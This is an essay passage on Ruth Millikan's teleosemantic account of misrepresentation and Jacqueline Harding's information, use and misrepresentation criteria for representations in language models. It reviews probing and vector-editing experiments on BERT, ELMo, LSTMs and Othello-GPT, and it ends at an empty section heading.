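# Ruth Millikan's misrepresentation criterion and the search for representations in language models

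## Millikan's account of how a representation can be wrong

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is an inner state that stands for something and helps explain the behaviour of the system it belongs to. For example, a person's belief that it is raining helps explain why they pick up a raincoat. The content of a representation is what must be true for it to be correct, in this case that it is raining. In *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation*, Polo Camacho and Symons (2021) imagine that the water on the person's window comes from a neighbour's misfiring sprinkler instead of rain, which makes the belief a misrepresentation.

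Many philosophers hold that a state which could never be wrong would not represent anything. But it is hard to explain in terms of ordinary physical facts what makes an inner state wrong. Nothing in a physical description of neurons marks one firing as a mistake. The philosopher Ruth Millikan offered an explanation in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* and developed it in later papers. Very roughly, a state can be wrong because it has a function that it can fail to perform. Theories that derive content from functions are called teleosemantics.

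### The disjunction problem

The obvious way to explain a representation's content is by what causes it. Smoke means fire because fire causes smoke, and perhaps a thought is about horses because horses cause it. As Boghossian formulates the idea in *Naturalizing Content*, an inner symbol expresses the property P if it is a law that things with P cause the symbol to occur.

Suppose that a cow stands outside the window at night, and in the poor light it causes the same state that horses cause by day. Intuitively, the observer has mistaken a cow for a horse. But cows at night are among the causes of the state, so by the formula the state means "horse, or cow at night". The animal outside fits that description, so the observer has made no mistake. Any other error would disappear in the same way, because whatever causes the state becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction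 problem, after the "or", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Smoke was a bad model from the start, because it means fire in this sense only where there really is a fire, so it cannot mean fire falsely.

Replacing causes with correlations does not help. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". On the most permissive use, any inner state that carries information about something represents it. Baker, Lange and colleagues point out that this gives no principle for identifying misrepresentations. They give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. At first she reaches left for an object on her right, and a natural explanation is that her visual system misrepresents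 where things are, even though her visual states carry as much information about those positions as anyone else's.

The mutual information I(X; R) measures how much knowing the inner state R reduces uncertainty about the position X. The prisms change which state goes with which position, but each position still has its own state, and this one-to-one relabelling leaves I(X; R) unchanged. Baker and colleagues think the permissive use serves some research well, but it cannot explain why the wearer reaches the wrong way.

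One could try to exclude the cow by letting the state mean whatever causes it under normal conditions, but "normal" then needs a definition. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines it historically. For mice, the normal conditions are those they were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive. Millikan rejects two other definitions. If "normal" meant average, tossing every mouse but one into outer space would make outer space the normal conditions for the mouse left behind, and its main disposition under those conditions would be to explode. If "normal" meant the conditions in which a thing works properly, the definition would be circular.

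### Proper functions

Millikan calls the job of a thing its proper function. Her short definition, which she warns is rough, has two parts. First, an item has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive, so pumping is the heart's proper function and the noise is a by-product. Second, an item can inherit F as a proper function from the device that made it, if F is the device's own proper function and the device normally performs F by making items like this one.

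Millikan defines an item's function by what its ancestors did, so the item keeps that function even when it cannot perform it. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that cannot open a can is still a can opener. Millikan herself draws the parallel with thought, saying that the mark of things with purposes is that the purpose may go unfulfilled, just as the mark of thoughts is that they can be false.

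Millikan defines function by history, so a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that formed by cosmic accident would have no functions. The organ in its chest would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because nothing that earlier hearts did explains why it is there. Without functions, nothing in the double could be defective either. Many people see this as a refutation. Millikan replies that she is giving a theoretical definition, like the one that identifies water with H2O, and that the double resembles a creature with purposes as fool's gold resembles gold. No such double has ever turned up, so the case gives little reason to reject the theory as an account of actual organisms. It does show that, on her theory, two physically identical systems could differ in whether they can make mistakes.

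Functions can come from an individual's learning as well as from the history of its species. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, describes a rat that eats soap, falls ill and from then on has a biological purpose of avoiding the taste of soap. The rat would have this purpose even if no rat had ever eaten soap before, because it follows from a general rule about food and illness that evolution built into rats. Whether training can also give functions to a neural network is disputed.

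### From function to content

Having a function is not enough to make something a representation, since hearts have functions and represent nothing. Millikan also requires that one mechanism, the producer, make the representation, that another, the consumer, use it, and that selection or learning have shaped the two to cooperate. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. The producer and consumer can also be whole animals. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive.

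The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains how a signal's content depends on what selection preserved its consumer for doing. On some past occasions, consumers of that kind did this successfully, in the way that explains why they still exist. The content is the condition that the producer's signals had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumers to succeed in that way. Diving saves beavers when there is danger and wastes their energy when there is not, so a splash at place *l* and time *t* means that there is danger at *l* and *t*. A single rule covers a whole family of signals, so a splash at a different place means that there is danger at that place.

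This answers the problem of the cow at night. Millikan's 1990 paper considers gerrymandered rules that fit an animal's past successes as well as the simple rule does, and she rejects them because the extra clause explains nothing. A coat keeps its owner warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red. If the mechanisms that use the "horse" state persisted because they dealt with horses, then "or cow at night" is as irrelevant as the coat's color, so the state means horse and applying it to a cow is a mistake.

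On Millikan's account, a representation can be false most of the time and still keep its meaning. Very few sperm reach an ovum, but the tail's function is still to get them there, because only the sperm that reached one left descendants. Similarly, a nervous beaver could give mostly false alarms, and its splash would still mean danger as long as the true alarms explain why beavers have the habit.

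Millikan's account assigns some odd contents. The frog's signal means "frog food here now" rather than "fly" or "small dark moving thing", since food is what the consumer needed. Paul Pietroski gives a further example with an invented species, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. The kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to see red things, which happens to keep them away from the predators in the valley below. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps them avoid predators. Pietroski thinks the state represents red, but on Millikan's account it represents the absence of predators, even though the kimu appear to know nothing about predators. Readers will differ on how bad this result is, but it follows from letting the consumer's needs fix the content.

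### The bacterium and the bar magnet

The most discussed example comes from Fred Dretske, who was looking in 1986 for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake". Some marine bacteria do badly in oxygen. They contain tiny magnetic particles, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the pull toward magnetic north also points downward, so a bacterium that follows it ends up in sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet nearby can reverse the pull, and the bacterium then swims up into oxygen-rich water and dies.

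On Millikan's account, the magnetosomes are the producer, the pull in a given direction is the representation, and the machinery that swims along it is the consumer. Swimming along the pull helped ancestral bacteria when the pull pointed toward water with little oxygen. Pointing north mattered only as a means to this, and if north had led upward, the bacteria that followed it would have died. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, which discuss her 1989 paper, therefore give the content as something like "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen". That content is false next to the bar magnet, so the bacterium misrepresents.

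The bacterium's particles still respond to the local field exactly as its ancestors' did, however. It misrepresents where the oxygen is because its surroundings have changed. A bacterium with a deformed chain of particles might also misrepresent where the oxygen is, swimming upward in the earth's ordinary field, but the cause would be a malfunction.

Millikan develops the distinction further with the example of hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through the angle of her image on his retina, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. An image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second calls for a turn of 130 degrees. The rule works because females are of a standard size and cruise at about 8 metres per second. Whether he follows it depends mostly on whether his body is working properly. Whether he catches a female also depends on the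 wind and on whether his target is a female at all, since hoverflies will chase pebbles and distant birds. A healthy male chasing a bird follows the rule perfectly but doesn't achieve its purpose, which is to catch a female. A blind male cannot follow the rule, though following it is still one of his biological purposes.

Accounts of Millikan often blur the distinction between misrepresentation and malfunction. In Wentworth and Petersen's *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for people who study the insides of neural networks, Petersen sums up teleosemantics by saying that "misrepresentation is just a species of malfunctioning". This is a fair first approximation, but the bacterium by the magnet is a counterexample, because it misrepresents even though none of its parts are damaged.

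Dretske defined indication so strictly that a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds. Since indication cannot be wrong, he proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something, which it may fail to do. But he saw that his bacteria's magnetosomes might have the function of indicating either oxygen-free sediment or the direction of the local magnetic field, and on the second description the bar magnet causes no error. Boghossian complains more generally that facts about function "go soft" exactly where the disjunction problem arises. Dretske's remedy was to require that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, which bacteria cannot do. Millikan instead asks what the consumer of the representation needs, not what its producer detects. Here the consumer is the swimming machinery, which needs low oxygen. That seems the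 better answer for this case, though the kimu objection still applies to it.

The biology is also less settled than the philosophical example suggests. The American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation* describes magnetic bacteria that seek an intermediate level of oxygen, and quotes the microbiologist Arash Komeili calling navigation by the earth's field "the best guess" about what the magnets are for. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports a New England species that swims the opposite way from its northern relatives. If content depends on selective history, claims about what these bacteria represent are no more certain than the guess about that history.

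### What is Millikan's, and how little it demands

The requirement that a representation be capable of error predates Millikan's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a common view and points to a 1957 paper by Paul Grice, and Petersen traces the underlying point to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century. Millikan contributed an explanation of how error is possible, though Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) lists Fodor, Dretske and Papineau himself alongside her among the first to develop this idea. Millikan has sometimes described the role of functions as explaining error and not as fixing content. The encyclopedia reasonably replies that the two tasks go together, because counting the cow as a mistake requires specifying a content that excludes it.

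On Millikan's account, a system can have representations without being conscious or even alive. In 2021 she wrote that the height of the arms on a working Watt governor represents the pressure in the engine's cylinder. The governor regulates a steam engine with a pair of weighted arms, which swing outward and upward as the engine runs faster and so close the steam valve. It has no beliefs or experiences, but it has representations in Millikan's sense because other parts use the position of the arms to do a job.

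That leaves room for language models, whose inner states are lists of numbers. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list, called an activation vector, for each position in the text. Machine-learning researchers commonly call any activation vector a representation, which is the permissive use in Baker and colleagues. To find out what information the vectors carry, researchers record them for many inputs with known properties and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the vector. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. If it does well on new inputs, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the rest of the network may still make no use of it. The probe's score also doesn't settle what counts as an error. Wentworth and Petersen imagine a network for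 cleaning up noisy images that receives a picture of a cow at night, activates its "horse" vector and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A probe that reads "horse" from that vector gets the animal wrong but may well have read the network correctly. Jacqueline Harding's 2023 test for representations in language models is an attempt to distinguish being wrong about the input from misreading the network.

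## Harding's three criteria and the tests for them

Researchers often explain a language model's error by what the model took its input to be. Harding (2023) gives a hypothetical example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. BERT, an early language model from Google, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher might suggest that it took "waltzes" for a verb, as in "she waltzes". This explanation assumes that something inside BERT represents parts of speech and has represented this one wrongly. Harding set out to make such explanations testable, and she only needs to assume that this one could be true or false.

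### The setting and the criteria

Harding divides a network in two at the point a researcher wants to study. The upstream system turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the downstream system turns h(s) into an output. In a language model, h(s) might be the vector for one word at the sixth layer, with the earlier layers upstream and the later ones downstream. The whole system performs a task, which consists of a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The inputs have some property Z, such as the part of speech of a particular word, and each input has a true probability distribution p(s) over the possible labels for Z. For "waltzes" in the example, p(s) assigns probability 1 to "noun".

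She suggests that the vectors represent Z if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the vectors for the task's inputs, taken together, carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the vector h(s) to misrepresent Z for an input s in the task.

Harding calls the three criteria "important building blocks in a theory of representation" rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, though she says in a footnote that engineers can treat them as roughly that. She wants supporters of different theories to be able to adapt them. The theories she names as compatible include Millikan's, which emphasises the consumer, as well as theories that emphasise the producer and theories that derive content from a state's role within the system. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*,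 includes criteria closely related to Information and Use but leaves out Misrepresentation.

Harding illustrates the criteria with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory. Roughly, Shea holds that a component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised. One of his examples is a machine that moves along a line and stops at a power source, guided by an inner register that tracks its position. The register's accuracy helps explain why the machine reaches the source, and its error explains why the machine stops elsewhere when noise disturbs the register. Harding adopts this pattern, so Use helps explain a network's successes and Misrepresentation helps explain its failures. But she stipulates the task and does not require that selection or learning shaped the system to perform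 it.

Harding allows that a vector can be wrong because the upstream system malfunctions or because the inputs have changed, as with the bacterium beside the bar magnet. She notes that some teleosemantic theories would not count errors from changed inputs as misrepresentation.

### Testing for information

The Information criterion is met if someone can train a successful probe for Z. A probe is successful if its average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. When an input has one true label, the loss is log₂(1/r) bits, where r is the probability the probe assigns to that label, so confident wrong answers have the highest loss.

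A low loss guarantees information because of how it relates to mutual information, which is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected loss is at least H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the vector is known. So I(Z; h) is at least H(Z) minus the probe's expected loss. For example, if a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.6 bits of information about whether the word is a noun or a verb. A high loss is only weak evidence that the vectors lack this information, because the probe may be a bad one.

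Harding takes this reasoning from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues. The paper also shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors that a model like BERT computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover properties that the network never uses. This makes the test easy to pass, so Harding's account depends mostly on the other two criteria.

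### Testing for use

To find out whether a system uses some information, a researcher can remove it and see whether the output gets worse. Defining removal is harder. A single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, just as one flash of a lamp means nothing without a code. The relevant way of decoding is the downstream system's, and nobody knows what that is. Researchers can follow every multiplication and addition the network performs, but they can't tell from the arithmetic where, if anywhere, the network takes parts of speech into account.

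Harding lets probes stand in for the downstream system. A proxy probe is a successful probe that could plausibly be reading the vectors as the downstream system does. She offers two provisional constraints. Proxy probes should be linear, because there is some evidence that even highly non-linear networks decode information linearly. They should also be as small as possible, so a probe doesn't qualify if a smaller one of the same type does at least as well. She considers it an open problem to give a full account of what makes a probe a plausible proxy.

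The entropy H of a probe's prediction measures how unsure the probe is. An edit a, which changes the vector h(s) into a(h(s)), reduces the information about Z if every proxy probe g for Z becomes less sure:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.95 before the edit and 0.6 after it, with the rest on "plural", its entropy would rise from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. The two probabilities need not become equal, and it makes no difference here whether the probe's first answer was correct.

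The edit must also leave other information intact, which is difficult because the same numbers carry information about many properties at once. Harding imagines BERT filling in the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us", where it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher degrades the information about which nouns are singular, and the difference in probability disappears. This could be because BERT was using that information. But if the edit also damaged BERT's information about the structure of the sentence, BERT might have failed to identify which noun was the subject, without using the information about singular and plural at all.

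Her control condition is meant to exclude such cases. For every other property Y, each proxy probe g′ for Y must make nearly the same prediction before and after the edit:

KL(g′(h(s)) ‖ g′(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over all labels z of p(z) log₂(p(z)/q(z)), and it is zero only when p and q are the same.

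Use holds for an input if an edit that meets both conditions makes the output worse "in an expected way". A referee gave Harding an example that shows why "in an expected way" is needed. A model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If blurring the information about number moves both to 50 percent, the model was probably using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99 percent for "was" and 1 percent for "were", the output may be worse, but the model still favors a singular verb, so the edit has probably disturbed something else, such as tense. Damage to sentences where number is irrelevant would also suggest that the edit failed the control condition.

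### Testing for misrepresentation

The test for misrepresentation corrects the information in a vector instead of blurring it. The edit has to bring every proxy probe for Z closer to the true distribution p(s):

KL(p(s) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < KL(p(s) ‖ g(h(s)))

The same control condition applies. The vector h(s) misrepresents Z if such an edit improves the output in an expected way. If the vectors for the task carry no information about Z, Harding says that they fail to represent Z rather than misrepresent it.

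The task in the "waltzes" example is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). It contains over 10,000 sentences from the linguistics literature, which experts have labelled as acceptable or not. To prepare BERT for the task, engineers add a linear classifier to its last layer and train the two together on some of these sentences. The classifier then outputs a probability that a new sentence is grammatical.

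Suppose, with invented numbers, that BERT gives "John danced waltzes across the room" a 0.3 probability of being grammatical. A researcher takes the vector for "waltzes" at a middle layer, and a proxy probe gives "noun" 0.2 and "verb" 0.8. The true distribution puts all the probability on "noun", so the divergence is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. The researcher edits the vector until the probe gives "noun" 0.7, which reduces the divergence to log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, and then runs the remaining layers on the edited vector. The probability of "grammatical" rises to 0.8. If the outputs of the other proxy probes for part of speech also moved toward "noun", and those of the probes for other properties did not change, the original vector misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

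In that case the probe's first answer, like the "horse" reading of the cow at night, correctly described the network's state even though it was wrong about the input. If the probability of "grammatical" had stayed at 0.3, the explanation would have failed for this vector, though a vector at another layer might still be responsible. Failure at an early layer would be especially hard to interpret because, as Harding notes, later back-up mechanisms could cancel the effect of an edit.

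The control condition cannot apply to every other property. Whether a sentence is grammatical is a property of the sentence. At BERT's last layer, the classifier that produces the output is a linear probe for that property, and a successful one if BERT is good at the task. An edit that left the classifier's prediction unchanged would leave the output unchanged, so it could never reveal use or misrepresentation. A researcher therefore has to exclude from Z whatever the system is supposed to work out, which requires some prior idea of how the system performs the task.

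Harding expects researchers to relax the condition. She suggests controlling for a finite list of properties that appear in plausible explanations of the output, keeping edits small, and comparing their side effects with those of random edits of the same size. Researchers also can't check every proxy probe, so they would train several and treat them as a sample. She presents the tests as an ideal, and the closer an experiment comes to it, the better it supports a claim about representation.

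### Systems that never fail

The criterion requires only that a vector could misrepresent Z, but the test detects only vectors that actually do. If a version of BERT gave the correct output for every sentence in the task with complete confidence, no edit could improve its outputs, so none of its vectors could pass the test. Its vectors could still represent Z, just as a person who has never mistaken a cow for a horse can still have thoughts about horses.

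The test also cannot detect a misrepresentation that doesn't make performance worse. A vector might represent "waltzes" as a verb when it is a noun, while later layers use other words to classify the sentence correctly. Harding allows for such cases when she says that misrepresentation will typically, though not always, make performance worse.

Creating an error on purpose seems better than adding harder sentences until the system fails. The set of inputs partly defines a task, so harder sentences would test the system on a different task, and Harding's verdicts are relative to the task. Her framework already includes edits that move the proxy probes toward any chosen distribution, true or false. A researcher could take a sentence that the perfect system accepts, push the vector for one of its nouns toward "verb", and see whether the system now rejects the sentence. If it does, undoing the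 edit would correct the vector and improve the output, so the edited vector misrepresents by Harding's definition.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for when a model's inner states count as beliefs. They call Harding's third criterion redundant for their purposes because a model that represents truth could always assign a claim the wrong truth value, and because checking whether the model uses the representation already includes switching those values to see what happens.

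The weakness of this repair is that no sentence in the task produces the edited vector. The experiment therefore shows that the downstream system can be misled, but not that the upstream system would ever mislead it. The words "at least in principle" are probably loose enough to allow this. But then Misrepresentation adds little to Use, because almost any property that passes a use test would automatically satisfy Misrepresentation too, provided the researcher swaps labels in that test instead of blurring them.

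### Undecided vectors

The test can also count indecision as error. Suppose that the proxy probes give "waltzes" 0.5 for "noun", the correct label, and 0.5 for "verb", and that BERT narrowly rejects the sentence as a result. The divergence from the truth is 1 bit. An edit that raises "noun" to 0.9 reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits, and BERT now accepts the sentence. By the definition, the original vector misrepresented the word, even though it never favoured the wrong label.

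Harding describes misrepresentation in two ways. In one passage, an incorrect representation leads the downstream system to treat the input as if it had a label it doesn't have, which an undecided vector need not do. In another, the downstream system interprets the vector as giving a distribution other than the true one. An undecided vector is wrong by this second description, because an even split is not the true distribution. The formal test follows the second description.

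One could defend the test by counting the probabilities as part of the vector's content. A vector that represents a word as 50% likely to be a noun would then be wrong if the word is certainly a noun. But on this view, a network that responded sensibly to ambiguous evidence would misrepresent its input almost every time. Philosophers of perception face a similar open question. In a reply to critics, Shea discusses Steven Gross's argument that Shea's theory does not settle whether probabilities belong to the content of a perceptual state or to the way the state represents that content.

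A simple repair would require every proxy probe to give most of its probability to a false label before the edit. The vector with 0.8 on "verb" would still count as a misrepresentation, and the evenly split one would not. But this assumes that the probe's probabilities show whether the network is undecided. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) warn in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that they may not. When an uncalibrated probe for truth gives a statement 0.5, the model may be uncertain, or the probe may be unable to tell true statements from false ones in that part of the space of vectors.

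Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained probes on true statements, false statements, and statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In experiments on 16 models, they found a signal for the made-up statements that was distinct from the signals for true and false ones. So, at least for truth, having no answer is not simply a midpoint between two answers. They also found that probes with only two labels often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false. Such a probe could make an uncommitted vector look like a firm mistake, and the vector would then pass even the stricter test.

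## What probing and editing experiments show by these criteria

When a probe reads "verb" from BERT's vector for the noun "waltzes", BERT may have misclassified the word, or it may have processed the word correctly while the probe relied on numbers in the vector that the later layers ignore. Harding's correcting edit, which changes the vector so that the probe reads "noun", can distinguish these cases. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the error was in BERT; if BERT still rejects it, the probe was probably reading something that BERT doesn't use.

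### What probe accuracy leaves open

A probe can be very accurate because of what it has memorised, so high accuracy does not avoid the problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

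| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe did nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encoded parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

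Harding uses control tasks to narrow down which probes can serve as proxies for the downstream system. That system presumably doesn't look up parts of speech in a memorised table, so a probe that can do so is a poor proxy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, and the best model for such a task memorises each word's tag.

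Even a very selective probe only shows that the vectors carry the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet probes for tense were 82.8% accurate on one of these networks, where guessing would give 50%, and 82.9% accurate on a network of the same kind trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with, since accuracy was only 61.4% when networks of this kind started from random vectors.

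*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a newer example, from language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. Probes perfectly separated legal positions from unreachable ones, partly by piece count, but the models never acted on the distinction, and nothing in their training rewarded doing so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity to indicate that a network "genuinely encodes" a property. That is fair if "encodes" means meeting Harding's Information criterion, but high selectivity doesn't establish Use.

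### Three ways to edit a vector

The simplest edit swaps in a vector from another input. To test whether a model tracks the number of the subject, a researcher could run it on "The man waves" and "The men wave", replace the vector for "man" with the vector for "men", and check whether the model now gives "wave" a higher probability than "waves". Harding points out that this assumes the vector for "men" is correct. If the model had represented "men" as singular, the swap would replace one singular representation with another. The method also requires two inputs that differ in only one property, and the model must represent everything else about them in the same way. These assumptions are most doubtful in studies of misrepresentation. For "waltzes", the researcher wants to know what BERT would have done if it had represented this word correctly, but a swap shows what it does with a vector from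 a different input.

Iterative null space projection removes information instead. A linear probe with weights w gives a vector h the score w·h, and the edit subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The score w·h′ is now zero, so the probe makes the same prediction for every edited vector. The researcher trains a new probe on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Harding notes that non-linear probes can still recover the property after this, so the method works only if the downstream system decodes the property linearly.

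The projection can also damage information about other properties. Suppose h is (3, 1), the probe for part of speech has weights (1, 0), and a probe for another property has weights (1, 1). The projection turns h into (0, 1), which reduces the second probe's score from 4 to 1. This violates Harding's control condition, and some properties must be affected in this way once there are more properties than numbers in the vector. Harding adds that the method is stronger than her test requires, since it maximizes the linear probes' uncertainty when a small increase would be enough.

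A gradient edit moves the vector in whichever direction most reduces the probe's error. For a linear probe with two labels, each step is

h ← h + α(p − g)w

where g is the probability that the probe gives to the label "plural", p is 1 if the word really is plural and 0 if it isn't, and α sets the size of the step. Since the edit uses the true label, it comes closest to Harding's test for misrepresentation. But researchers usually compute it from a single probe, whereas her test requires every proxy probe to move toward the truth. Nor does anything in the formula protect other properties. Harding suggests training probes for those as well and adding a penalty for each one whose prediction moves away from its original value.

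### Early experiments

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Harding's criteria and concludes that probing and editing experiments provide preliminary evidence that language models represent grammatical properties. The earliest correcting edit that Harding discusses is from Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*. They studied an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. Each test sentence had at least three words between the subject and the verb, and the network passed if it gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Other nouns between the subject and the verb can cause errors, as "children" might in "the man with the children waves".

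Probes for singular and plural were less accurate on the sentences that the network got wrong. They were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun, which suggested that the network had stored the number incorrectly from the start. Giulianelli and colleagues paused the network just after the subject, used a gradient edit to move its state toward the correct number, and let it process the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited network rated "suggest" slightly more likely than "suggests", but the edited network rated "suggests" clearly more likely. Probes at later words also became more accurate, so the correction persisted.

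This supports all three criteria, though not strongly. There were only 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences. The edit relied on one probe for each part of the state it changed, and the only check for side effects was that the probabilities of other words stayed much the same. The probes had also learned to predict the number of the verb, which is the answer to the test. Subject and verb have the same number, so the edit might have corrected the network's record of the subject or added information about the verb. The errors the probes found at the subject favour the first reading but don't rule out the second.

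In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used null space projection to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed a property from the vectors that feed BERT's output layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of directions at random. Before any edit, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because this version of the test let it see the word it had to predict.

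| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

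The result for 12 part-of-speech tags is good evidence of Use. Removing the tags damaged BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, the drop was similar (from 57.0% to 33.3%, against 54.6% for random directions). Performance recovered fully when they supplied the correct tags again and retrained the output layer, which suggests that the loss of the tags could account for the damage. Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without them. This is Information without Use at this stage of the network, though BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

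The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests. The edit removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. When the word was hidden, both removals did equal damage, so by Elazar and colleagues' own standard that test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. None of these edits is evidence for or against Misrepresentation, because they only remove labels and don't correct them.

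The best-known edits of this period were to Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to continue them with legal moves. That normally requires knowing the position, which isn't obvious from the list of moves. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, discs in Othello keep changing colour, so a black disc placed on E5 three moves ago may be white by now.

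Probes could read the board from the model's vectors. But as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the vectors and compute the board from that. To rule this out, researchers edited the vectors so that the probe read a different board, and the model's moves changed to suit that board. Nanda and colleagues then found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is, and that simple vector addition was enough to control its moves. Because the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, a linear probe for black and white could misread a board that the model had represented correctly, which would be a probe error.

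The board edits are strong evidence of Use. They support Misrepresentation only in the weak sense that someone can make the model wrong about the board by replacing a true board with a false one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the evidence for Information by training seven language models on Othello and recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. An attack from *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) could help find mistakes that a model makes by itself. At each turn, the attacker picks the legal move that makes a board probe most wrong. If the model then makes an illegal move, and correcting the board in its vectors makes it choose a legal one instead, the model had misrepresented the board.

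### Correcting recent models

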